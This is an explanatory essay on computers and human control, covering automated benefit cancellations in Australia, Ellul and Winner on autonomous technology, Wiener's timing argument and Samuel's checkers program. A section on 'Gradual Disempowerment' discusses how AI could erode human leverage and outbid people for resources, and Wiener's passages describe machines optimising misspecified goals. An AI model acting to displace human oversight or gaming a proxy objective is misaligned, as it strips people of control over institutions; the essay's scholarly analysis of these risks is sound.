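# Computers, Autonomous Technology and Human Control

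## What autonomy and control mean when the machine is a computer

Computers now make or recommend many decisions that officials, clerks and loan officers once made in person. Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers and engineers have argued about how this affects human control. Part of the argument is older than the computer and concerns whether people direct technology as a whole or have lost control of it. The rest is about particular machines, and whether software that decides, learns and acts faster than people can follow weakens human control in a way that a steam engine did not. Writers on every side use the words "autonomy" and "control", but often mean different things by them.

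### A cancelled benefit

The Australian government pays income support to people who are looking for work. In return, they must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since 2018, a large computer system has tracked whether they do so, under a scheme called the Targeted Compliance Framework. People get demerit points for missing tasks, and those with enough points enter a "penalty zone". There, they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second, and the third leads to cancellation of the payment. Before that last step, an official checks whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, the official records the failure, and the software immediately cancels the payment.

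Until April 2022 this matched the statute, under which the official had to reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may", so someone had to consider whether cancellation was right in the person's circumstances. A job seeker who missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day might, for example, keep the payment. Nobody changed the software because, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the employment department's policy staff assumed that its lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment. The software continued to cancel payments unlawfully, and 964 people lost their income support before the department's Secretary, its most senior official, paused these cancellations in July 2024. The pause was still in force in August 2026, when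 the present Secretary, Duggan, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations would probably resume in early 2027, with a person involved in key parts of the decision.

One of those 964 people might fairly complain that "the computer decided". The complaint could be about the country, where Parliament changed the law but the machinery carried on as before, so perhaps the public no longer controls what it has built. It could be about the machine, which cancelled the payment without an operator. Or it could be about the claimant, who lost a say in their own life. Evidence for one of these complaints may not be evidence for another.

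### Three senses of autonomy

The complaint about the country falls under what philosophers call the *autonomous technology thesis*, which holds that technology as a whole develops by its own requirements and that deliberate human choice does not steer it. The French thinker Jacques Ellul and the American political theorist Langdon Winner gave the thesis its best-known forms. Son stresses in *Autonomous Technology* that it concerns the whole technological system and its unintended consequences, not the history of any single device. The Australian case is therefore rather weak support for it, because two agencies failed to update one system and a public servant did eventually stop it. A defender of the thesis would have to show that such failures are the normal condition of a technological society.

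*Machine autonomy* is a machine's ability to carry out tasks for some time, in conditions not fully foreseen, without an operator's intervention. Computer scientists use the word in roughly this sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) distinguishes from the autonomy that moral philosophers attribute to persons. Machine autonomy comes in degrees. Wheeler's *Autonomy*, a chapter for a handbook on the ethics of AI, describes a mild form, which a machine has when people give it significant control within some domain, as they do with self-driving cars and some weapons. Full autonomy would require the machine to arrive at its own plan of life and revise it in light of experience.

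To describe the degrees of autonomy in between, Wheeler borrows from the philosopher Margaret Boden. She considers a system more autonomous when its own history has done more to shape its behaviour, when more of that behaviour arises from within instead of from a designer's plan, and when the system can better examine and alter its own workings. The benefit software had almost none of these features, because it gave one fixed response to one entry by an official. The harm in Australia did not come from a machine that had become too independent, and the same may be true of much of the harm computers cause.

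*Personal autonomy* is a person's capacity to govern their own life by reasons they accept. It depends partly on money. The usual payment was at most 836.50 Australian dollars a fortnight, against a poverty line of about 978 dollars for a single adult, so a claimant who lost it had few choices left. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan argue in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that inconsistent decisions also threaten autonomy because people cannot plan around them. Consistency isn't enough, though, since the Australian software was perfectly consistent. *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021) offers a stricter standard, the Reasonable Endorsement Test, under which an action is permissible only if it accords with principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse. A job seeker could perhaps endorse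 a rule that ties payment to effort, but it is hard to see how anyone could endorse losing the payment without the review of personal circumstances that the statute required.

Each of these can occur without the others. Several countries use alcohol locks, which keep a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. An alcohol lock has almost no machine autonomy, and a government that requires it has made a deliberate choice about technology. But the lock restricts the driver, and an older version of the encyclopedia's entry, *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, reports the objection that such devices deprive people of the ability to act voluntarily.

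A self-driving car can take a blind passenger to an address she chose, under a licence that the city can withdraw. The car has a lot of autonomy, the passenger has more say over her life than before, and the city still controls whether the car may operate.

Son comes close to giving an example of the autonomous technology thesis on its own. People freely choose computer programs, and no program has to act by itself, but people choose in the belief that progress in computing is inevitable, and nobody can alter that progress. The thesis is less clearly separated here, because Son thinks such a society also erodes human freedom, though more subtly than a cancelled payment does.

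### What it takes to control something

Wheeler argues that self-government in machines amounts to control. The word "governor," for example, once named James Watt's device for regulating the speed of a steam engine. But people use "control" for several relations, which the example of a thermostat can help to distinguish.

Control requires more than causing an effect. A child who bumps into a thermostat's dial may make the room warmer, but she doesn't control the temperature. *Operational control* is the ability to observe a running system and change or stop what it does. A householder has it while she is at home and awake, because she can notice that she is too warm and turn the dial back. She can also set the rule in advance by choosing 20 degrees. The thermostat then switches the boiler on and off without further decisions from her, and it still makes sense to say that she controls the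 temperature.

Wheeler takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the point that nobody who controls a thing controls every cause that acts on it. A skilled footballer cannot command the wind but can allow for it, or even use it, and still control the free kick. So the fact that programmers cannot foresee every input their program will meet does little to show that they lack control over it. Their control depends on whether the program's responses to those inputs still serve what they wanted.

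In the house, one person causes the action, watches it and sets the rule. With a payroll program, different people do these jobs. A clerk starts the monthly run. A supervisor may look through the payslips and halt the run before any money moves. The tax authority sets the tax rates, the employer sets the wages, and a programmer turned these rules into code, perhaps years ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that designers of automated systems determine ahead of time how decisions should go but rarely see the effects on the people concerned. If the code contains a mistake, the clerk causes an underpayment every month without having set any of the rules, and the supervisor can stop only the errors she notices.

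The Australian official was in roughly the same position as the clerk. Entering the failure caused the cancellation, but the software acted at once, so the official had no time to reconsider. The Secretary could stop the process, but only imperfectly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman counted a further 45 people who received automated cancellations, under a neighbouring provision, after the decision to pause.

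A newer Australian scheme shows that a person can be present, informed and qualified and still lack operational control. According to Socialmag's *Aide à domicile*, a professional gathers the facts when an older person is assessed for care at home, and two algorithms then set the person's funding and place in the queue. An assessor who thinks the result is clinically wrong has no authority to change it. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that in October 2026 the Ombudsman called for a change in the law to let assessors override the result. The Ombudsman's office did not test whether the algorithms' results were clinically sound, so the case is evidence about who holds control, not about whether assessors would make better decisions.

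A learning classifier is a program that learns from examples how to sort cases into groups, such as wanted and unwanted email. Its owner can switch it off and watch what it lets through. But she has not written down what makes a message unwanted, and she may be unable to find out afterwards what criteria the program uses. She still has control in advance, but of a different kind, and understanding it requires knowing a little about how people make such programs.

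### Where people's choices enter

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. In a *rule-based system*, the instructions include criteria that people wrote, such as "reject the application if the applicant lacks the required licence". Legislators or managers choose the criteria, and programmers translate them into code. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that official policy is often too vague to code as it stands, and that programmers who settle the vague parts are in effect making policy without the authority to do so.

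Written rules also limit everyone to what the rule-writers anticipated. One American system for deciding who should get a state-provided caregiver had a field for foot problems. An assessor recorded that one person had no foot problems because that person was an amputee. A human decision-maker would have seen immediately that the entry, though accurate, defeated the purpose of the question.

A *learned model* gets its criteria, or at least the weight of each, from data. Suppose a lender scores applicants by a simple formula:

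score = *a* × income − *b* × number of missed payments

Real models have many more terms and usually a more complicated form. In a rule-based system, someone at the bank chooses *a* and *b*. To make a learned model, the bank's staff collect the records of past borrowers, including whether each one repaid, and run a procedure that adjusts *a* and *b* until the scores predict repayment as accurately as possible. Nobody chooses the two numbers directly, but people do choose the target (repayment rather than, say, the borrower's need for a loan), the records to learn from, the features that may enter the formula, and the score below which the bank refuses a loan.

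The target, meaning what an algorithm is trained to predict, matters most and is easy to overlook. Barocas and his co-authors recount a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that chose patients for a programme of extra medical care. Its developers had trained it to predict healthcare costs, apparently as a stand-in for healthcare needs. Black patients cost less to treat than equally sick patients of other races, partly because of unequal access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how much they would benefit. This choice of target is usually described as an oversight, but Barocas and his co-authors add that the healthcare system may really have wanted to reduce costs, in which case the target matched its aims exactly. Whether or not it was an oversight, people made the decisive choice when they selected the target.

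Sometimes a model is trained to imitate human judgement, as when a school trains one to reproduce the marks that teachers gave to past essays. The model may come close to those marks by rewarding a sophisticated vocabulary, which tends to go with good writing but does not test logic or factual accuracy. People have chosen what the model should imitate, but they cannot be sure how it does so. This is a problem of *opacity*, which means that a system's users, or even its makers, cannot follow how it works. An auditor with access to a written rule can read it, but a large learned model contains no such rule to read.

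A machine's ability to learn is separate from its autonomy. A program could learn from past data which streets police should patrol, and a sergeant could still hand out the printed list each morning. The benefit software did not learn, but it cancelled payments by itself.

### When a person is responsible

If something goes wrong with any of these systems, people will want to know whom to blame. Philosophers disagree about a great deal here, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds three conditions in most accounts of moral responsibility:

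- **Causal contribution.** The person's action helped to bring about the outcome, and he or she had some control over it.
- **Knowledge.** The person knew, or could reasonably have known, what might follow.
- **Freedom to act.** The person could have chosen otherwise, and outside forces did not wholly determine the action.

Computers can strain all of them. In the payroll example, the causes were spread over several people and many years. As for knowledge, judges in some American states have used risk scores to help sentence defendants without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because the company that made it kept the method secret. Freedom shrinks when software takes over the application of rules. In some administrations, computers now issue decisions on student loans, speeding tickets and tax returns almost unaided, and the discretion a caseworker once had, for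 instance to let someone off with a warning, has moved to the managers and computer experts who design the system.

Under these conditions, it is unclear who is responsible for the cancelled benefits. The official who recorded the failure contributed to the outcome, but may not have known that the law had changed, and used software that did not allow for the new discretion. Whoever programmed the cancellation in 2018 wrote a rule that was lawful at the time. Australian law treats a computer's decisions under the scheme as the Secretary's, so the Secretary is legally responsible for them even without having looked at any of the cases. Whether the Secretary is also morally to blame depends on what he or she knew and could have done, and on how much of the failure was due to staff who drafted the amendment without checking the software. Some philosophers expect that learning machines will produce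 cases in which nobody meets the conditions, and call this a *responsibility gap*.

### Five positions

Five positions on computers and human control have shaped the debate. Ellul, and with reservations Winner, saw modern technology as a system that no one controls, and on this view computing completes it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that programs can escape the control of the people who make them. Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early program that learned to play checkers, replied that a machine only carries out human intentions, and those who agree with him regard computers as instruments of people and institutions. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should not hand certain decisions to computers, however capable the machines became; the philosopher James Moor thought fewer decisions should be off limits. Defenders of the most recent position, *meaningful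 human control*, believe that engineers and institutions can design human control into autonomous systems.

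## The view that computing completes a technological system no one steers

In Jacques Ellul's view, officials, programmers and ministers all make decisions, but each chooses only the next improvement to a system that nobody directs as a whole. On this view, computing completes the system because it brings records, planning and judgement under the kind of method that had already reorganised factories and transport. When Australia's benefit software kept cancelling payments unlawfully, the Ombudsman could name the department at fault, but Ellul would have thought this explained very little.

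### Ellul on technique

In *The Technological Society*, published in English in 1964, Ellul used "technique" to mean all the methods, in every field of activity, that people have arrived at by reasoning and that are the most efficient of their time. Hanks and Hanks (2015), in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, stress that this includes rules, procedures and institutions as well as objects. A tax form, a sales script and a timetable for vaccinating children are all techniques in this sense.

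Ellul also claimed that technique augments itself. Langdon Winner reconstructs the reasoning in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), a different work from Son's of the same title. It begins with an attitude: people in every trade believe in technical improvement and work at it constantly. Ellul then plays down the inventor. Once enough small advances have accumulated, almost any competent person who tackles a problem will solve it, so it hardly matters who does. And an advance in one field opens up others, as the internal combustion engine made possible both the car and the submarine. Ellul concluded that technical progress is geometric, meaning that it multiplies instead of growing by steady additions. A simple count shows why combination might speed things up. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs, while twenty can form 190. (That is still slower than geometric growth, and most of the pairs would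 be useless.)

Ellul could accept that governments choose which research to fund and that campaigners can win laws against pollution. His claim was about the whole ensemble of techniques, which he treated as a reality distinct from the people in it, much as the sociologist Émile Durkheim treated society. He thought that individual choices do not at present make a difference at that level.

Winner finds several mistakes in Ellul's account. Ellul treated science and technique as one, although they remain largely separate activities. He pictured knowledge as accumulating smoothly, whereas historians of science describe conflict and sudden changes of direction. He also ignored the difference between discovering something in a laboratory and applying it in the world, where people make many of the choices. Still, Winner thinks that critics who stop at these points avoid Ellul's main question of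 where technology as a whole is going and who decides.

Ellul returned to that question in *The Technological System* (1977). According to *Technique and Control*, a scholarly study of his thought, he held that changing one technology always forces changes in many other objects and methods, and that each successful technique creates problems that call for more technique.

The computer strengthens this case because it can join separate techniques into one system. A hospital might once have kept its appointments, drug stock and bills on separate paper systems, with clerks carrying information between them. When connected programs handle all three, a new diagnosis code may change what the pharmacy orders and what the insurer pays. But Ellul already thought that techniques depended on one another before most offices had a computer, so on his own terms the computer tightened connections that already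 existed.

The computer's history fits Ellul's account less well. *Technique and Control* notes that the Allies' need for ballistic calculations in the Second World War drove the computer's early development, and that the US Department of Defense built the network from which the internet grew. Particular organisations funded both for their own reasons. The same study finds that Ellul tended to play down such sponsors and emphasise technique's internal logic.

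### Drift and reverse adaptation

Winner prefers the term *drift*. Many people introduce technologies for narrow reasons, the effects combine, and nobody has the job of looking at the result. He takes an example from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the area for fishing trips, and the herders soon bought their own because the machines made the annual roundup much faster. The change had effects that nobody chose. The herders no longer spent the winter close to the animals, which went wild. The herds also shrank, possibly because the chases exhausted pregnant females. Families that could not afford fuel and repairs sold their stock, and a fairly equal society quickly became an unequal one.

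Winner thinks drift also defeats ordinary interest-group politics. People who don't yet know that a change will harm them cannot organise against it, and by the time they know, they can often only ask for compensation.

Ellul and Winner are closer than they first seem on whether technology has a will. Ellul warned his American readers that events would go as he described only if people failed to pull themselves together, and he accepted that technique advances by meeting social needs. But he also wrote that the ensemble of techniques has a life independent of human decision. Winner argues that people give up decisions they could make, which he calls *somnambulism*, or sleepwalking. In his account, societies assume that technology is a neutral tool and argue only about whether to use it well. They never debate how to build it, even though its construction settles a great deal about how they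 will live. He says it is as if the American founders had slept through the constitutional convention of 1787. He therefore treats technology as a kind of legislation, which people can in principle amend if they pay attention to how it is built.

Winner uses the term *reverse adaptation* for people adjusting their ends to suit the means they have. In one of his examples, which involves computers, American colleges relied on entrance tests that a machine could score, so the tests measured only what a student could show by marking squares with a pencil. Teachers and students learned what counted, and some teachers warned the testing organisation that schools would stop valuing writing if the tests left it out. The schools had adopted the tests to find out whether they were producing educated students, but people were beginning to define education by what the tests measured.

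Software can do the same to an agency's idea of need. For example, a city housing office that aims to house the people in greatest need might buy a database that gives each applicant ten points for every bedroom the household lacks and one point for every month on the waiting list. A family that is short of one bedroom and has waited two years would get 34 points. Another applicant might have applied three months ago because a violent former partner had found her address. She would get 3 points, because her home has enough bedrooms.

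At first the staff know that the score of 3 is wrong. A caseworker types the facts into a notes field, which the ranking program ignores, and telephones a colleague to move the woman up the list. Then the office sets a target of housing everyone with more than 30 points within a year. Managers teach new staff to call these applicants "high need", and the city council sets the budget by counting them. When someone proposes adding a field for violence, an analyst objects that it would make this year's figures impossible to compare with last year's. The office's purpose is now to house people with high scores, although nobody voted for that.

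The amputee's case in the American caregiver program was at least an obvious failure. In the housing office, people have begun to lose the sense that the form leaves anything out. They could still regain that sense. The council could add the field next week and accept a break in its statistics.

### When nobody can see the whole

Large systems also create what Winner calls the loss of agency, in which even people who are paying attention may not understand enough of the system to direct it. He cites an evaluation of the American bombing of North Vietnam, which found that by July 1966 the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South. Intelligence staff were good at counting the bridges, roads and railway tracks that the bombs destroyed, but they had no adequate method for judging whether the destruction was helping to achieve the campaign's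 purpose.

Another of Winner's cases shows how hard it is to tell a real loss of control from a perceived one. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm ordered the German army to mobilise, then told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the advance in the west. Moltke replied that this was impossible because the railway timetables had taken a year to prepare. Winner takes the story from the historian Barbara Tuchman, who also points to evidence that the army could have stopped. If so, the Kaiser lost control at least partly because he believed an expert who said the advance could not be halted.

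Joseph Weizenbaum, who commented on Winner's manuscript, saw the computer as a more conservative force. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he discussed the common remark that the computer had arrived just in time, as governments and businesses were running out of ways to handle their growing paperwork. He agreed, but thought it had arrived just in time to save institutions that might otherwise have had to change. If the American government had become unable to administer its welfare programmes, it might have replaced much of them with, for example, a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes through the tax system. Computers allowed it to keep the programmes and the thinking behind them.

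Weizenbaum's claim is hard to test because it depends on a history that did not happen. Without computers, overwhelmed offices might just have hired more clerks or served fewer people. But if he is right, people can use computing to put off a political choice, whereas Ellul's account of technique might suggest that computing only pushes society forward.

### Institutions that need people less

Ellul and Winner wrote when organisations still needed human labour for almost everything they did. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen to those organisations if AI could do most of the work. They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures now give people a fair amount of what they want, partly because people act deliberately, by voting, going on strike or boycotting a company, and partly because institutions depend on human labour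 and thought, and so suffer when people do badly. They think this dependence probably matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

A state that raises nine-tenths of its revenue from taxes on wages and on what workers buy will eventually become poorer if its government ruins the schools. If it raised the same share from companies that run on AI, bad schools would cost it very little, and it would have less reason to listen to parents. A ruler who depends on human soldiers and police also has to worry that they will refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Replacing them with machines would remove that worry.

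No AI system has to seek power for any of this to happen. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to companies that don't, and states that rely on people for defence may fall behind their rivals. People also can't simply use one institution to correct another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but its citizens would depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but lose their say over the direction of the economy and the state. In the extreme outcome, they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

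The best historical evidence for this comes from *rentier states*, which live largely on outside income such as oil revenue and are often less accountable to their citizens. But Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, so the source of a state's money cannot be the whole explanation. Norway also taxes its workers heavily, though, which a state in the scenario might not do. The argument also depends on AI becoming a better and cheaper substitute for people in nearly all kinds of work. If people remain necessary for a substantial part of that work, they keep some of their leverage.

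The process could begin well before that point. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. If the teams' output costs less but reflects human values less well, important work could gradually come to reflect those values less, even while people still do part of it.

The published replies dispute different steps of the argument. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the scenario as technologically determinist, because all its feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, quarrelled over them and organised against them, and he expects fear of advanced AI to cause major conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives. This is a fair criticism of the scenario's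 emphasis, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They think that surveillance could make protest ineffective and that companies would spend their growing wealth on influencing politics. Jedlička shows that other futures are possible, but he would need to say more about why opposition should succeed against surveillance and corporate influence.

Another hope is that law will protect people even when they have nothing to bargain with. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines this hope with a formal model of bargaining. People lose nothing when bargaining breaks down if an AI can get what it wants without taking anything they have, but they have less to fall back on if it outbids them for land and energy. Institutions can protect a weaker party by making the stronger one lose heavily in a conflict, but only while that loss is large compared with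 what the AI can produce. After that, a law would need an enforcer to bind the AI, and people's safety would depend on the enforcer's aims.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether the outcome would be bad. He argues that the aristocracy lost influence as a result of the industrial revolution and few people regret it, so a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the aristocrats lost power to other humans and could live as ordinary citizens in the society that followed. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could live equally well under institutions that had no use for them. Even *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper, grants that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive, and that this constraint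 would disappear if AI made their labour obsolete.

### Mystification and the problem of testing

Critics of the autonomous technology thesis have long objected that it obscures human choices. When a manager says that "the technology requires it", someone has usually made that choice. Hanks and Hanks offer the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as an example of society adapting to a technology. Congress limited what nuclear power companies would have to pay after an accident, because full insurance would have been too expensive for them. But one could equally say that legislators voted to help an industry, and voters can then see whom to hold to account. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars of technology widely recognise an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism. People who believe that a technology is unavoidable have little reason to debate it, and the lack of debate helps to make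 it unavoidable.

This objection is stronger against Ellul than against Winner. Winner complains that theorists of technological evolution "discover" the eclipse of mankind only because they left human agents out of their categories at the start. He describes drift as something people do or fail to do, so one can ask who adopted the snowmobile or who vetoed the new database field.

It is also hard to say what would prove Ellul wrong. If a campaign succeeds in banning a pollutant, he can answer that his claim was about the ensemble of techniques, not any particular one. If a society managed to redirect the ensemble, he could say that people had finally pulled themselves together, as he always allowed they might. Cases where governments have withdrawn computer systems after public protest therefore count against a simple version of the thesis, but not clearly against his.

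Kulveit and colleagues do better by proposing measures such as AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. High numbers alone would not show that people had lost control, because people can delegate a great deal and still be in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) usefully adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence over important decisions and have no realistic means of getting it back. In the housing office, one would check whether the council could still change the points. Kulveit is less convincing in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, where he describes how intelligent readers "flinch" from the argument, for instance by turning to technical details of the economics. Some of them probably do, but the argument depends on one of those details, which is whether machines will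 outcompete people in nearly all tasks.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe suggested in 2015 that determinism holds under some conditions but not others. Groups that reject a technology with large military or economic advantages tend to lose territory or wealth to groups that adopt it, unless they eventually adopt it too. Under strong competition, societies therefore end up with much the same technologies whatever their members would have preferred. This shows most clearly over long periods and large areas, while people's choices can matter a great deal in a single city over a few years.

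Japan's experience with guns fits this well. Its rulers restricted firearms, which threatened the samurai's position, and succeeded while the country remained isolated. In the nineteenth century foreign powers began to look threatening, and Japan went back to making guns. Hanks and Hanks read the episode as a sign of technology's general tendency to advance, but it also shows that a society without dangerous rivals could resist a technology for a long time.

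Dafoe's condition distinguishes cases that Ellul's theory treats alike. Competition cannot explain why the Australian employment department's software kept running, since no rival agency was threatening to cancel benefits faster, but poor communication between lawyers and policy staff can. The imaginary housing office has no competitors either. A bank deciding how much of its lending to leave to AI does have competitors, but a government can impose the same rule on all banks so that none gains by dropping human oversight. The thesis is most plausible for armies and for the industries that states regard as vital to their power, because no higher authority can impose such a rule on states. States could still agree on limits, but each would need a way to check that the others were complying.

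## The view that programs outrun the people who make them

People who are fully able to stop a machine may still realize too late that they should have. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), based his argument about automation on this danger. His concern was narrower than Ellul's. He asked whether the people in charge of a single machine could keep up with it, even with the switch in reach.

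### Wiener's timing argument

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people may understand and criticise a machine's behaviour too late to prevent damage. He conceded that they may in principle be able to understand every element of that behaviour sooner or later, but the machine may finish its task long before they do. He was disputing the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in, which people took to mean that the makers could step in and change its course at any time.

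He compared this to driving. At 50 kilometres an hour, a driver who needs a second and a half to react travels about 21 metres before touching the brake, so the car will hit a wall 15 metres ahead however good its brakes are.

Wiener pointed out that human action depends on feedback, because people act, observe the result and correct themselves. Being able to stop a machine is therefore not enough. He compared the operator of a very fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound. The patient cannot stand up because they can no longer sense where their limbs are or whether they are about to give way. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but not know when to use it.

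The argument amounts to a comparison of times. People can prevent a harm by intervening only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

An off switch shortens only the time needed to act. A faster machine leaves less time before the harm, and a machine whose workings are hard to follow takes longer to understand. The inequality is not in Wiener's article, but it fits his examples, including one that suggests even a slow machine can outrun someone who is measuring the wrong thing. He imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner had enough time to stop production, but presumably he was watching the production figures, which looked excellent, while the news about sales reached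 him late.

Wiener thought that trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever of them is faster. For example, fifty years in the development of science are like a day in one person's life, so a scientist can see only a small part of where the work is leading. This view is close to Winner's idea of drift, though Wiener simply advised scientists to keep using their imagination to examine where new powers might lead.

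### Getting the purpose right in advance

Wiener wrote that if people can't interrupt a machine, they had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they give it is the one they really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards an official from the factory where his son works arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering the family £200 as consolation. The father had wished for the money without stating the conditions he took for granted, such as his son's safety.

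Wiener's most serious case was nuclear war. He thought armed forces would quite likely use learning machines to decide when to launch their missiles. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. Its programmers would have to train it on war games and write the rules for who wins. For example, if the rules awarded points for destroying enemy bases, the machine might find a policy that won on points but left its own country in ruins.

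Four years later, he suggested a remedy in the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*. He argued that there are no experts in atomic war because nobody has experience of it. So he wanted machines to show people what would happen if they pushed the button in many different circumstances, and especially when not to push it. This would leave the action to people and give them back time to think. But it helps only if the decision can wait, and an officer who believes that missiles are already on their way may have only minutes.

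Wiener also saw a contradiction in wanting a machine that is both very intelligent and completely obedient. He observed that slaveholders had wanted the same of their slaves, and that a clever Greek philosopher owned by a dull Roman must often have ended up directing his master. The analogy assumes that the machine, like the philosopher, has interests that conflict with its owner's, but an intelligent machine need not have any interests. A weaker version of the argument doesn't need that assumption. A master who cannot judge the advice he receives has to follow it or ignore it, and if it is usually good he will mostly follow it. He then depends on the adviser whether or not the adviser wants power. In the interview Wiener said the main danger came from people, whom he accused of intellectual laziness and of worshipping gadgets.

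### What the checkers program showed

Wiener's chief evidence that machines could surpass their makers was a program for playing checkers (draughts, in Britain), which Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, explained how it worked. The program looks several moves ahead and gives a score to each position it might reach. It assumes that the opponent will always pick the move that is worst for the program, and on that assumption it works backwards to find its own best move. The score is a weighted sum, like the lender's formula for loan applicants, but with features of the board as its terms. In simplified form:

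score = *a* × piece advantage + *b* × mobility + *c* × control of the centre + …

Samuel supplied a list of 38 further terms, and the program used 16 of them at a time alongside piece advantage. The program had to find the weights, mostly by playing against a second version of itself. Samuel called the learning version Alpha. The other version, Beta, kept the same weights throughout each game.

After each move, Alpha compared the score it had earlier given a position with a new score it got by looking further ahead. Samuel called the difference delta. Suppose we ignore the pieces, and Alpha gives mobility a weight of 4 and control of the centre a weight of 1. If a position rates +2 for mobility and −1 for the centre, its score is 4 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 7. If the later calculation gives only 3, delta is −4, and the first score was too optimistic. Mobility had raised that score, so it should probably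 get less weight, and control of the centre, which had lowered it, should probably get more.

A single move is poor evidence, so the program set the weights from a running record of how well the sign of each term agreed with the sign of delta. It replaced any term that repeatedly ranked last with one from the reserve list. When Alpha won a game, the program copied Alpha's weights to Beta. When Alpha had lost three games, the program usually set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero, in case Alpha had settled on a mediocre strategy that small changes could not improve.

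Wiener reported that such machines could clearly beat the person who programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. Samuel's own figure was 8 or 10 hours of machine time. The difference hardly matters, and Samuel's other numbers are consistent with both figures. His first series of 28 training games averaged 68 moves each, which would take at most 16 hours at his usual limit of about 30 seconds a move.

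The strength of the program's opponents matters more. In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener granted that Samuel was no expert and that he could beat his program again after some instruction and practice. By the end of the first series, people who watched it called the program "a better-than-average player", but it still could not win with two kings against one in a corner. Years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported great improvement but still no program that could outplay the masters.

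Wiener argued that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's habits, he would have had no trouble defeating it. But knowing how a program works is not always enough to beat it. Someone who writes a program to multiply twelve-digit numbers knows exactly how it works and will still be slower than it is. A checkers program with fixed weights could also beat its author by looking further ahead. Samuel's notes on the training offer better evidence for Wiener's claim. At least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point in those 28 games, and two of them returned to the top of the list with their signs reversed. The program never learned to play in a conventional way, and Samuel could not have predicted its style from the instructions he had written.

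Samuel could no longer foresee what the program would do, but he kept nearly all his operational control over it. He could halt the training, return the program to an earlier state by hand and change the list of terms. He also fixed the sign of the piece-advantage term so that having more pieces than the opponent counted as good. Samuel noted that with the sign reversed, the program would try to lose its pieces, and training would make it better at losing them. The example supports Wiener's warning about purposes, although Samuel replied to Wiener that machines only carry out human intentions.

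### Programs that nobody understands

Joseph Weizenbaum thought that people could lose control of a program even if it did not learn. In "Science and the Compulsive Programmer", a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he described the authority of one person writing one program. He called the programmer the lawgiver of a private universe, and thought that no emperor had ever commanded such dutiful troops. In another chapter, "Incomprehensible Programs", he turned to the large systems on which governments and armies relied.

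Teams of programmers build such systems over many years. Each person adds a part or repairs a fault, usually without a theory of how the whole should work, and most of them have moved on by the time the system is in regular use. Weizenbaum concluded that nobody can any longer state the rules by which the system reaches its results, so nobody can properly criticise them. He also concluded that the system can only grow, because nobody dares to make large changes that might break it beyond repair. He quoted Wiener's article and wrote that what Wiener had described as a possibility had long since become reality.

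Wiener's operator might understand the machine if it ran more slowly, but Weizenbaum's users could stop theirs for a month and still not find anyone who understood it. *The Limits of Computation*, a study of Weizenbaum's ideas in light of modern chatbots, takes up his concern that systems become indispensable to users who no longer understand them. Ronni Rosenberg's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, develops the point by closely linking the incomprehensibility of large systems to the need to take them on trust.

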